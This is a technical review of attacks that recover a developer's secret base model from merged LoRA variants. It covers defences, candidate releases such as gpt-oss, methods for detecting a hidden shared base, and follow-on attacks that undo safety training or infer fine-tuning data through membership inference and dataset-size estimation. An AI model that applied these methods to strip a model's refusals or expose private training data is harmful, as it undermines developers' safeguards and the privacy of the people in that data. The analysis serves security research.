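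It is unclear whether a model could tolerate this much noise. The 8-bit format in the Nemotron release has gaps between representable values 16 times as wide as those in bf16, so its typical rounding error is larger than this noise, and developers publish models in that format. But Altaf added random matrices as large as real post-training updates and found that one of them reduced a model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 60% to 5%. A developer would have to measure the damage for each model.

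Adding the same random matrix to every variant would hide the base's exact weights better than adding independent noise to each. Averaging the variants would shrink independent noise, but it would not remove a matrix they all share. Still, if the variants remain usable with either kind of noise, the recovered base would probably be usable too and behave much like the original. Nobody appears to have tested either kind of noise against the attack.

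### Keeping part of the model in secure hardware

One later paper did test a defence against Spectral DeTuning, though for a different kind of release. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, consider a company that installs a model and its adapters on customers' devices. Their method works in three steps:

1. The company removes the largest pieces of each base matrix's SVD, usually four, and installs only what remains.
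2. It adds the missing pieces to every adapter, so that base and adapter together still give the right result.
3. It removes the largest pieces of each adapter and keeps them as a secret key in secure hardware.

The model works badly without the keys. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, images lost their structure and the score for matching them to captions fell from 0.267 to 0.118. With the keys, the results were the same as before apart from negligible numerical errors, and computation increased by less than 1%.

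Ahn and colleagues then ran Spectral DeTuning on their protected model, using adapters from Horwitz and colleagues' benchmark. The error in the recovered weights stayed high as they added adapters, but two simpler kinds of key, one random and one made from the adapter alone, failed to protect the base model. Their experiment also comes closest to an independent check that the original attack works.

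The method does not suit openly published merged weights, because anyone who runs such a model on their own computer must have all of its weights. Its security also depends on the keys. An attacker who extracted the decrypted weights of several variants would again have W + M_1, W + M_2 and so on, which are the inputs to the original attack. The researchers exclude leaked keys and physical attacks on the hardware, and claim practical resistance, not a mathematical guarantee. Retraining the protected model on 100,000 examples restored part of what the defence had removed, raising its caption score to 0.231.

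### Aligning the model before making variants

The best-supported choice for a developer publishing several merged LoRA variants is to align the model once, make every variant from the aligned model, and publish nothing that branches off from an earlier version. An attacker could then recover at most the aligned model from the variants, whichever algorithm they used.

This adds little work, since many developers already build their products from one aligned model. The main drawback is that every published product must start from the same alignment, even if different safety training would suit it better. The attack can also still recover the aligned model, which matters if the developer wanted to keep that secret too.

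The alignment update must be large enough to hide the pre-trained weights. If the developer aligned the model with a small LoRA update or a short run of reinforcement learning and saved it in bf16, most of its weights could be identical to the pre-trained ones. An attacker who recovered the aligned model would then have most of the pre-trained model too. Supervised training of all the weights is safer in this respect, since it left at most 19% of them identical in the models that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues measured. But a changed weight may have moved only slightly, and a developer would still have to test whether someone could undo the alignment by other means, such as further training.

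## Are there real releases to which this applies?

A developer is exposed to this attack only if it keeps a base model secret while letting other people download several merged LoRA variants of it. Many developers withhold their bases and many use LoRA, but it is hard to find a release that clearly does both. A real target has to meet four conditions:

- Nobody outside the developer can get the base, or an adapter that would expose it by subtraction.
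- At least three variants descend directly from that base, with updates that are independent of one another.
- The developer made the variants with LoRA, or with something almost as restrictive, and merged the updates.
- The attacker can download the merged weights in a format precise enough to separate the updates from rounding errors.

The last two conditions need not hold when fine-tuning changes the weights so little that rounding erases most of the change, because the published file then contains much of the base model whether or not the developer used LoRA.

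### Why most public fine-tunes don't qualify

Hugging Face and Civitai host many LoRA models with a common source, so Horwitz and colleagues considered it reasonable to assume that an attacker could find several variants of one base. But having many variants doesn't mean that the base is unavailable. Anyone who fine-tunes a model with LoRA on their own machine must already have the base, and most people who do this downloaded it from the same website. The 15 Stable Diffusion adapters in the main tests are typical, since anyone could download Stable Diffusion 1.5.

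Some models on these sites could still have hidden bases. A hobbyist might fine-tune a public image model, keep the result private, and publish several merged LoRA variants of it. The attack would then recover the private model, although this would reveal little, because that model is only a hobbyist's fine-tune of a public one. A developer might also withdraw a base that people had already fine-tuned, and the surviving variants could be enough to recover it.

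Model descriptions don't help much in finding such cases. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no information about which model they came from.

### Official releases without a base

The more serious targets would be developers' own model families. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues observed that developers were releasing foundation models in several versions, as Meta did with the general, Python and instruction-following versions of Code Llama, and that LoRA was becoming part of how people trained leading models. They knew of no developer that had used LoRA to align a foundation model released in several versions, and they wrote partly to warn developers about combining the two practices. It is uncertain whether such a release exists as of 2026, because developers often leave out the training details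 needed to tell.

Withholding the base model is now common. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, reviewed ten releases from January and February 2026 and remarked that many companies share only their fine-tuned models. When Zhipu published the base models of GLM-4.5 in 2025, Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#13)*, called releasing base models "rare these days". Both remarks are impressions from people who follow releases closely rather than counts.

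The European Open Source AI Index, a public database that rates the openness of AI models, provides a rough count of such releases. In August 2026, it listed no base model for 13 of about 120 model families, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, LG's EXAONE, Upstage's Solar, Liquid AI's LFM2 and xAI's Grok 2. The proportion is low partly because the index includes many older models and many fine-tunes of public models such as Llama.

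However, a missing name doesn't prove that the developer is hiding a base. The index lists the base of Kimi K2.5 as "unspecified", but Moonshot's technical report, which Raschka quotes, describes the model as built on Kimi K2 by further pre-training. A listed name doesn't prove that the base is public, either. For Microsoft's Phi family, the index lists only "Phi-4", so it is unclear from the entry whether Microsoft published an earlier, purely pre-trained version.

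### gpt-oss

When OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it withheld their base models, as the AI newsletter Interconnects pointed out that day in its article *gpt-oss*. Jack Morris's retrained version of the smaller model only approximates its original base model.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights in 36 layers and gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion in 24 layers. They were trained separately, so neither helps an attacker recover the other's base. OpenAI post-trained both with reinforcement learning similar to that used for o3, and trained them to refuse harmful requests. Reinforcement learning can be done with or without LoRA, so we can't tell from this description whether the updates have low rank.

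In October 2025 OpenAI added a second model of each size, which labels content using a policy that the user supplies. OpenAI trained these models from the finished gpt-oss models, according to its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), so their common ancestor with gpt-oss is gpt-oss itself, which is already public. The same is true of every fine-tune that outsiders make from gpt-oss, so an attacker still has only one useful variant of each hidden base.

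The number format may expose more of the base than the variants do. OpenAI stores over 90% of the weights in a 4.25-bit format and post-trained the models with those weights in that format. If reinforcement learning moved most weights by less than the gap between neighbouring values the format can represent, the published files contain many of the base's weights in rounded form. Only OpenAI can check this, because no one else has the base.

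### Families with several variants

Cohere's Tiny Aya, released in February 2026, almost fits the attack, but Cohere published the base model, so there is nothing to recover. Raschka lists five models with 3.35 billion weights each: the base, one balanced across languages, and three tuned for South Asian languages, for European and Asia-Pacific languages, and for West Asian and African languages. If Cohere had kept the base secret and made the four tuned models from it by separate LoRA runs, an attacker would have one more than the minimum of three.

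Regional versions of one model are an ordinary product, and a developer could easily publish them without the base. Tiny Aya would be a useful test because anyone can subtract its base from the four other models and check whether the differences have low rank. If they do, the attack could be tried on a family that a developer released for its own purposes. The published language-model tests did not use such a family.

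Large developers often change a model too much between versions for LoRA to be a likely choice. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion further tokens of text and images. Alibaba made its programming model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, from the pre-trained Qwen3-Next through further mid-training, which resembles pre-training on more specialised data, and then post-training. Developers usually train all the weights in stages of this size. A company that can afford to pre-train a model also has less need of LoRA's savings. Smaller companies that produce many specialised models are therefore likelier targets, though a large developer could still use LoRA for a short final stage such as alignment.

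### Why developers keep bases back

Horwitz and colleagues say base models are withheld for safety, but that may be only part of why OpenAI withheld the gpt-oss base. OpenAI expected that determined attackers might fine-tune the released model to get around its refusals, so it tried this itself on the larger model. The fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" capability threshold for biological and chemical risks or for cyber risks. This argument for releasing the model would hold even if the base became public.

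Commercial motives are plausible too. A competitor can adapt a base model more freely than a finished assistant, and a base model shows more directly what pre-training achieved. Interconnects noted that OpenAI also withheld its training data and code, so the missing base model may reflect a policy of publishing only the finished model.

### Custom models for private customers

The attack may fit private deliveries better than public releases. Suppose a company fine-tunes a secret model for each of its clients, some of whom need to run it on their own computers. LoRA is a natural way to make many versions with little compute, and merging is the natural way to deliver them to clients who don't have the base model. Each of these clients then holds one variant of the same secret model.

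A client with only one variant can't recover the base model's weights, but three clients who pooled their files might be able to, and so might a thief who stole the files from all three. A single client could also collect enough variants by ordering models for several departments.

Regular updates could have the same effect if the company trains each new version from the secret base, because the client then receives another useful variant every time. If the company instead trains each version from the previous one, their common ancestor is the first version, which the client already has, so the updates don't reveal W.

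Such arrangements are confidential, and outsiders cannot easily tell how common they are. A company that lets customers use their custom models only through an API is not exposed, because the customers never receive the weights.

### Recognising a shared hidden base

An attacker can tell from the files, without the developer's documentation, whether several variants came from one base by LoRA. One sign is that some layers are identical in every file. Another is that the variants differ by low-rank matrices in the remaining layers, whereas models from different bases ordinarily differ by full-rank ones.

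Horwitz and colleagues tested a hard case by mixing a Stable Diffusion 1.4 variant into a set of 1.5 variants. The two versions are close relatives from the same family of five models, but the 1.4 variant still had a full-rank difference from every other model, because the further training that separated the versions had changed the weights in every direction. The rank test can therefore distinguish variants of one base from variants of its close relatives.

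A low-rank difference doesn't prove that there is a hidden base. One of the models may be the parent of the others, but three models are enough to find out. Suppose a public model has two children, each made with an independent rank-16 update. The children differ from the parent by rank 16 and from each other by rank 32. If all three models were instead variants of a hidden base, again with rank-16 updates, every difference would have rank 32. The rank of the first model's update is

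r_1 = (rank(W'_1 − W'_2) + rank(W'_1 − W'_3) − rank(W'_2 − W'_3)) / 2

which gives (16 + 16 − 32)/2 = 0 for the parent and (32 + 32 − 32)/2 = 16 for a variant of a hidden base. The linear program that Horwitz and colleagues use to estimate ranks requires every rank to be at least one, so it would assign the parent a rank of one. An attacker looking for hidden bases should allow zero.

The attacker should also subtract public models of the same shape from each variant. If a public model differs from every variant by a low-rank matrix, it is either the base or another of the base's variants, and the same calculation shows which.

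If the variants are in bf16, the attacker must count only the singular values that are larger than the rounding error. Measuring the overall similarity of the weights would still reveal a common origin, but probably wouldn't distinguish Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 1.5.

Anyone with enough storage could apply the rank test to model families whose developers don't name a base model. The results would be better evidence of whether suitable targets exist than documentation is.

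### Reconstructing family trees

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen addressed a more general problem, which is to work out from a collection of models which ones came from which. Their method, Model Tree Heritage Recovery (MoTHer), uses only the weights and works in four steps:

1. Group the models into separate families according to the distance between their weights.
2. Within each family, calculate a distance for every pair. For fully fine-tuned models this is the Euclidean distance between their weight matrices, averaged over the layers. For LoRA models it is the highest rank that the difference reaches in any adapted layer.
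3. Estimate which model in each pair came first.
4. Connect the models into the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for every link that contradicts the estimated order.

The third step depends on how training affects extreme weights. For each layer, the researchers compute the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the weights' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a distribution with more extreme values has a higher one. The researchers found that kurtosis rises almost steadily during pre-training and falls during fine-tuning. So when one model is a fine-tune of another, the parent is probably the one with the higher total kurtosis across its layers. The rule reverses for further pre-training, so the user has to say which kind of training each model had.

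The researchers built a collection of more than 500 models to test the method. The main part is four sets of 105 image classifiers. Each set has five families, and each family has one pre-trained model, four children and 16 grandchildren. All five pre-trained models share an architecture, so the families can't be told apart by architecture. A link counts as correct only if it joins the right two models in the right direction.

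| How the models were fine-tuned | Correct links |
|---|---|
| LoRA, various ranks | 100% |
| LoRA, one rank throughout | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning | 94% |
| A mixture of LoRA and full fine-tuning | 83% |

Accuracy on the mixed set was 90%, according to the paper's text, both overall and for each of the set's five families separately. Replacing the rank-based distance with the ordinary one lowered LoRA accuracy on the first set from 100% to 78%. In a single family with five generations and 121 models, accuracy was 79%. The method also recovered three of the four links between the five official versions of Stable Diffusion, wrongly placing version 1.4 below 1.3 instead of beside it.

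These results suggest that an attacker could sort a large collection of models into families. The grouping step made no mistakes on the main sets, though it was given the number of families. Storing half of the models in a coarser number format lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But that rounding could prevent exact recovery of the base, so an attacker may be able to show that two models are related without being able to compute the base they share.

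The tree itself is less useful for finding a hidden base. MoTHer assumes that every model except the root of a family came from another model in the collection. If the real parent is missing, the algorithm will still choose one of the parent's children as the root and attach the others to it. An attacker would have to use MoTHer for the grouping and then apply the rank test to check whether the apparent parent is really a sibling.

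Other provenance methods mostly test whether a suspect model came from a particular known model. According to Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, Yu and Wang's (2024) method picks a model's parent from a list of candidates, but it has to run data through the models and can't tell which of two related models is the parent. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) also traces variants to a base. A developer can use such methods to find out whether a competitor has copied its model, but an attacker looking for an unpublished base has no candidate to test.

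### Detecting LoRA through an API

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) suggests that outsiders might detect LoRA updates even when a company publishes no weights. Like the attack by Carlini and colleagues, this idea relies on the limited number of dimensions that a model's token scores can span. The paper calls the space of possible scores the model's image. A user can map this space by collecting enough outputs, and can map it again after the company updates the model.

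If the scores change but the image stays the same, the company has changed its hidden instructions to the model or trained only earlier layers. If the image changes completely, the company has probably fine-tuned all the weights. A low-rank change would point to LoRA. Finlayson and colleagues proposed detecting such a change by factoring the outputs from before and after the update into hidden states and two last-layer matrices that differ by a low-rank matrix. They left an efficient way of doing this to future work.

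With exact outputs, a simpler check should be enough, which is to count the dimensions that the outputs from before and after the update span together. Suppose the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the update to the last layer has rank 64. The two sets of outputs then span at most 4,096 + 64 = 4,160 dimensions, whereas outputs from two unrelated last layers would ordinarily span 8,192. Real outputs contain rounding errors, which could make a small full-rank update hard to distinguish from a low-rank one.

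The check also can't detect LoRA in the layers where developers most often use it. In the Mistral tests, for example, all the updates were in attention matrices. Such an update changes the scores but not the image, just as a new hidden instruction would. Even if the check did detect LoRA, an attacker would learn only that the company uses it, and would still need the variants' weights to recover the base.

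## What does an attacker gain from the exact base weights?

A developer may keep a base model secret to keep dangerous abilities out of reach, to protect the commercial value of pre-training, or both. Secrecy also helps keep the fine-tuning data private, whether or not the developer intended that. Recovering the weights adds least to the safety risk, which Horwitz and colleagues stress, because anyone who can download a variant can retrain it to behave much like a base model. The exact weights are somewhat more valuable to a competitor. Their most distinctive use is in attacking the privacy of the fine-tuning data, because subtracting the base from a variant isolates everything that fine-tuning changed.

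### Does recovery undo alignment?

Horwitz and colleagues present weight recovery as a way to reverse safety training. They argue that it "compromises the entire model" because it restores the original weights, while other attacks on alignment, such as prompts written to get past a model's refusals, restore particular abilities. They call this a safety vulnerability in existing models and warn that it could have catastrophic consequences in future superhuman models.

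The claim is correct if the developer aligned each variant separately. The attacker then gets the pre-trained model, as in the Mistral tests, and doesn't have to search for prompts that work. But the attack requires the weights of several variants, and an attacker who has even one can train it further, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss to test for misuse. To judge what recovery adds, one should therefore compare the base with a retrained variant, not the published one.

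A base model is also awkward to misuse because it continues a text instead of answering a question. An attacker who wanted a capable assistant without refusals would probably have to fine-tune the recovered base again. Training the refusals out of a variant instead could leave the rest of its fine-tuning in place.

Recovering the base weights could matter more if the developer had used fine-tuning to remove dangerous knowledge from the variants, not just to make them refuse harmful requests. The base model would still contain all of that knowledge, while an attacker who retrained a variant would have to find out how much of it remained. Horwitz and colleagues did not test this case.

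### gpt-oss-20b-base

Jack Morris published gpt-oss-20b-base, his retrained version of the smaller gpt-oss model, less than two weeks after OpenAI released the original in August 2025. VentureBeat (2025) reported that Morris, a researcher at Meta and doctoral student at Cornell Tech, had first tried and failed to get base-like behaviour through prompting.

The retrained model continues ordinary text and no longer reasons step by step by default. It also complies with requests that OpenAI's version refuses, including for help with weapons and other illegal activities. In short tests, Morris got it to reproduce passages from three of six books word for word, so some memorised text was still accessible.

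Morris said he had "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error", meaning the probabilities the base assigns to possible next tokens. He did not claim to have found OpenAI's original weights. His model also kept some traces of alignment. It sometimes answered as a polite chatbot when a prompt looked like a conversation with an assistant, and it could still reason through problems in OpenAI's original chat format, though less well than before.

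The size of the error is unknown because only OpenAI has the real base model to compare with. Morris planned to try the approach on other instruction-tuned models, such as Alibaba's Qwen family. Several Qwen base models are public, so anyone could measure how close retraining comes to the real base in those cases.

### Recovery and retraining compared

The two routes suit different attackers:

| | Weight recovery | Retraining |
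|---|---|---|
| Variants needed | At least three; five to twelve in the main tests | One |
| How the developer made them | Separate LoRA updates to one base | Any method |
| Training data needed | None | Text to train on |
| Result | The weights of the common ancestor, almost exact in most layers | New weights that behave roughly like a base |
| Computing in a known case | Mistral-7B: at most about 11 hours on one desktop graphics card | gpt-oss-20b: four days on eight H200s, a data-centre graphics card |

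Recovery clearly takes less computing than retraining, though the figures aren't directly comparable because gpt-oss-20b has about three times as many weights as Mistral-7B. The main difficulty with recovery is finding enough variants, and gpt-oss doesn't have enough. Retraining gpt-oss-20b took 768 card-hours, which many companies and research groups can afford, and needed nothing from OpenAI beyond the model download.

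Retraining and recovery also fail differently. Retraining gives a usable model even if it stops early or goes slightly wrong, and the attacker can judge the result by talking to it. Recovery can stall far from the base, although the attacker could usually tell from the loss. When recovery succeeds, the model has none of the leftover behaviors that Morris found, except those from training shared by all the variants.

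Someone who wants harmful answers has little use for that extra precision. If a developer has published the weights of aligned variants, recovery therefore adds little to the danger that retraining already poses. Recovery requires no training data or skill in training models, but with retraining only the first attacker needs these, since anyone can copy the retrained model once somebody has published it.

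### What can a base do that a variant can't?

Researchers value base models because their output is more varied and because comparing a base with its variant shows how alignment changed the model. A retrained model is a poor substitute in that comparison because it mixes the effects of the developer's training with those of the retraining. A competitor is more likely to care whether the base has knowledge or abilities that the variant lacks.

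*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) reports that the base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 0.6836 out of 1 on a task from a public competition, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.5681. The model had to list every correct answer to questions such as which countries border a given country or where a person died, without looking anything up. About a fifth of the questions had no correct answer.

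Those two scores overstate the effect of the weights, because Khalil and Mourad also prompted the models differently. The base model completed a list of example sentences, while the tuned model answered questions in its chat format. When they ran the same completion system on both versions, the gap shrank from 0.116 to 0.085, and they attribute this remaining gap to the weights alone. The gap was also 0.085 for the smaller Gemma 3 12B, but only 0.016 for Mistral-Nemo and zero for Gemma 2 27B. It therefore depends on how the developer tuned the model, and four pairs of models on one task are too few to say how large it usually is. The study doesn't show how large the gap would be for a variant made with LoRA.

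In the models that lost most, drawing more answers from the tuned version did not make up the difference. Khalil and Mourad asked both versions of Gemma 3 27B for the areas of 100 places, several times each. The base model gave the right figure at least once for 95% of the places, and the tuned model did so for 69%. They conclude that the tuned model forgot facts. The facts may instead still be in the weights but have become very unlikely to appear, in which case retraining might bring them back. If fine-tuning overwrote them, an attacker would need the original weights to recover them. Nobody appears to have tested which explanation is correct.

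Having both sets of weights also lets an attacker build models in between. Given the base W and a variant W', these have the form

W + λ(W' − W),

where λ is 0 for the base and 1 for the variant. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, tried nine values of λ on 18 open models. They used 21 language tasks, such as classifying texts and extracting answers from documents, and put a few solved examples in each prompt. The fully tuned model was never the best choice. For 17 of the 18 models an intermediate version beat both ends, and for the remaining one the base itself did best.

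However, the gains were modest. The best intermediate model beat the better of the two originals by more than half a point on a 100-point scale in 15 cases, and by 2.5 points at most. The base alone scored only about 0.3 points higher than the tuned model on average, with a higher score in nine pairs and a lower one in the other nine. The intermediate models were also worse at open-ended questions from users. The versions that did best on the 21 tasks had win rates against GPT-4 that were 0.9 to 16.6 percentage points lower than those of the fully tuned models. For some larger models, an intermediate version improved on the tasks with almost no such loss. Llama 2 70B, for example, gained 5.9% on the 21 tasks while its win rate fell by no more than 1%, both in relative terms.

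An attacker without W might get some of this benefit by averaging variants, which weakens the parts of their updates that differ. But the attacker needs W to choose λ freely for a single variant.

### How much is the base worth to a competitor?

A competitor who has downloaded a variant already has most of what the developer paid for in pre-training, and can fine-tune the variant for its own purposes. Recovery removes the developer's style, refusals and chat habits, and perhaps restores some knowledge. That makes a cleaner starting point for a new product, but the published results suggest an improvement of only a few points on some tasks.

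A recovered base could reveal more about how the developer made it, since base models may repeat memorised text more readily than fine-tuned models do. Morris's test with book passages gives some idea of what outsiders could learn about secret training data. With the exact base, they could run such tests without having to account for the effects of fine-tuning on the answers.

Selling a product built on recovered weights would also be risky for a competitor. If the competitor published the weights, the developer could recognise them more easily the more exact the recovery was. A competitor that offered the model only through an API would be harder to catch.

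Recovery is therefore a moderate commercial threat. It matters most when a developer deliberately limits each variant, for example to one narrow job, and the base model could support many other products.

### Recovering the base also reveals the updates

Once an attacker knows W, one subtraction per layer gives the update in every variant:

M_i = W'_i − W.

The attacker then knows how fine-tuning changed each weight, though not the factors B and A. In the SFT test, the typical error in the recovered weights was 6 × 10⁻⁹, about 1/8,000 of a typical change, so the updates would be almost exact too in most layers.

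The subtraction also works on variants that were not used in the attack. For example, an attacker who recovers W from three LoRA variants can later subtract it from a fourth model that the developer made by full fine-tuning. This reveals that model's update, even though the model would not have helped recover W.

An attacker who has separated the updates can combine them. Adding two variants and subtracting the base gives W + M_1 + M_2, a model with both rounds of fine-tuning. Earlier research found that adding weight changes can combine their effects in meaningful ways, as Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*.

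The more serious consequence is for the fine-tuning data. If the base is public, anyone can compute a merged variant's update by subtracting the base weights from the variant's weights. Keeping the base secret hides these updates too, though the developer may not have thought about this, and recovering the base exposes them.

### Finding substitute training data

Several research groups have used a base or an update to infer something about fine-tuning data. They all already had the base or update they used, so none of the results below involved a recovered base.

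Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, looked for public texts that could replace a secret training set. (The first author is the Morris who made gpt-oss-20b-base.) Their method, SELECT, works in three steps:

1. Use the fine-tuned model to label a large collection of unrelated public texts.
2. For each text, calculate the direction in which training on it would move the weights, both at the base and at points between the base and the fine-tuned model.
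3. Pick texts one at a time so that their combined effect points towards the fine-tuned weights.

To test it, they fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, a small language model, on several classification tasks. They then selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages for each task and trained a new model on those alone. The table gives the new model's accuracy:

| Task | Random passages | Passages chosen by SELECT | Real training data |
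|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (positive or negative reviews) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on web documents and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 3.3 with random passages, 2.3 with the selected ones and 2.0 with the real data.

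The selected passages did a similar job to the real data but did not resemble it much. They were only slightly closer in meaning to the real AG News texts than random passages were (a distance of 1.07 versus 1.11), and the difference was even smaller in the Llama test. SELECT therefore threatens the commercial value of a training set more than the privacy of the people described in it.

An attacker would also have to adapt the method to LoRA. To save computation, Morris and colleagues calculated the directions only for the network's last layer. LoRA often leaves that layer unchanged, as it did in the Mistral tests, so SELECT would have no update to match. The attacker would have to use the adapted layers instead, which would take more computation. Morris and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows which training algorithm the developer used and for how many steps.

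### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference attacks come closer to breaching privacy. The attacker already has a text, such as a patient's record, and wants to know whether the developer trained on it. Models usually predict their training texts better than other texts, but they also predict ordinary, repetitive texts well even if they weren't trained on them.

With the base weights, an attacker can better judge whether a text was used in fine-tuning by comparing how well the base and the variant predict it. If both predict it well, the text is probably just easy, but if only the variant does, fine-tuning is the likelier reason. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) added this comparison to five existing attacks and tested fifteen attacks in all on LoRA fine-tunes of three public models. Each test used 512 texts from the training data and 512 others.

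They scored the attacks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. For Llama 2 7B, the best results were:

| Fine-tuning data | Without the base | With the base |
|---|---|---|
| News articles (AG News) | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| Chatbot conversations (OAsst) | 0.687 | 0.721 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 0.689 | 0.775 |

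Having the base weights improved the best attack in every case, but an attacker without them already did well above chance. For an attacker who would otherwise have only a variant, recovering the base would therefore raise the AUC by between 0.03 and 0.09 in these tests. An AUC of 0.775 is also too low for an attacker to be confident about most individual texts. When the developer trains for many more rounds than is sensible, the best attacks reach an AUC close to 1, with or without the base.

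The choice of layers made a larger difference than the base did. On the news data, adapting only the attention matrices of Llama 2 cut the best AUC from 0.765 to 0.601. The published Mistral variants also adapt only the attention matrices, so their training data may be relatively hard to identify even for someone who has the exact base.

Ran and colleagues tested rough substitutes for the base model, using models they had trained on similar news and models trained on text the target had written. Both helped some attacks, though generally less than the true base did, and they made the strongest attack worse. A retrained model such as gpt-oss-20b-base might do better, since the comparison uses the model's predictions and not its weights directly, but they did not test one.

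### Estimating the size of the data set

An update can also indicate how much data the developer used. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) found that training LoRA fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion on fewer images produces larger updates, probably because the model overfits small datasets faster. Their method, DSiRe, compares the singular values of each adapted layer with those of models fine-tuned on known numbers of images. It finds the closest match for each layer and predicts the dataset size that occurs most often among those matches.

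For sets of one to six images, DSiRe was right 69% of the time, with an average error of 0.36 images. For sets of up to 50 images, it was right 86% of the time, with an average error of about 1.5. Limiting the possible sizes to 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 made the second task easier. A real attacker wouldn't have such a short list and might not know the developer's training settings either. Changing the batch size, the number of images the model processes at once, lowered the accuracy to 81.5%. Mirroring the training images, a common way to enlarge a small dataset, lowered it to 60%.

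The three researchers who wrote the weight-recovery paper also worked on DSiRe, and the two attacks combine well. Weight recovery gives the attacker only the product BA of each update, not the separate factors A and B that Salama and colleagues had. But when they used only BA, the accuracy was still 85%. The attacker would need the recovered base again, to fine-tune it on datasets of known size and get models for comparison.

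The number of training images is not very sensitive in itself. Salama and colleagues suggest that an attacker trying to reconstruct the images could use it to know when to stop, and that a stock-photo company could use it to check how many of its pictures a customer had used.

### Finding out what the data was about

Other methods infer the subject of the fine-tuning data without any candidate texts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. The method runs the base and fine-tuned models on the same unrelated web texts and takes the difference between their activations. The average difference over the first five tokens indicated the subject. For the baking model, it corresponded to words such as "culinary", and adding it to the model's activations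 during generation produced text similar to the training data.

An automated investigator based on GPT-5 used these clues to guess why each model had been fine-tuned. Compared with investigators that could only chat with the models, it did more than twice as well at naming the broad purpose and over 30 times better on specific details. But the traces mostly disappeared when the training data also included unrelated text, so broad fine-tuning, such as ordinary alignment, may reveal much less.

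Goel and colleagues trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it learned from fine-tuning. They made 4,760 small updates, each teaching a model to bring up one topic, but only after a secret code. On 100 updates held back for testing, the model's descriptions of the topic averaged 4.76 out of 5. Guesses from its answers to twenty ordinary questions, asked without the code, averaged 1.38. An attacker needs the base model to train the adapter, which learns from thousands of fine-tunes of that base. The method has also generalised poorly so far. An adapter trained to name hidden topics was almost useless for summarising news stories that a model had learned.

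### How exposed is the fine-tuning data?

There is no obvious reason these methods would fail with a well-recovered base. Membership inference and activation differences depend on how the base behaves, and in the published tests the recovered image models behaved almost exactly like the originals. DSiRe takes a vote among layers, so a few layers that converged poorly should do little harm. Success is less certain for the Mistral SFT models, because some of the text generated by the recovered models may have differed noticeably from the originals' text. Rounding to bf16 could also erase part of an update before the attacker sees the file.

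The private customers of a company that fine-tunes the same secret base model for each of them probably have the most to lose. Suppose one customer collects three variants through its own departments and recovers the base. If another customer's model later leaks, the first customer can isolate the fine-tuning update and look for signs of what the other customer trained on. Without the base, it could still test individual texts against the leaked model, but less accurately, and it would find it much harder to estimate the amount of training data or identify its subject.

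Even then, none of these methods extracts the training data from the weights. Depending on the method, the attacker gets substitute data, the probability that a given text was in the training data, an estimate of the data's size, or a description of its subject. Data used in any training that all the variants share is better protected, because the effects of that training remain in the recovered base.
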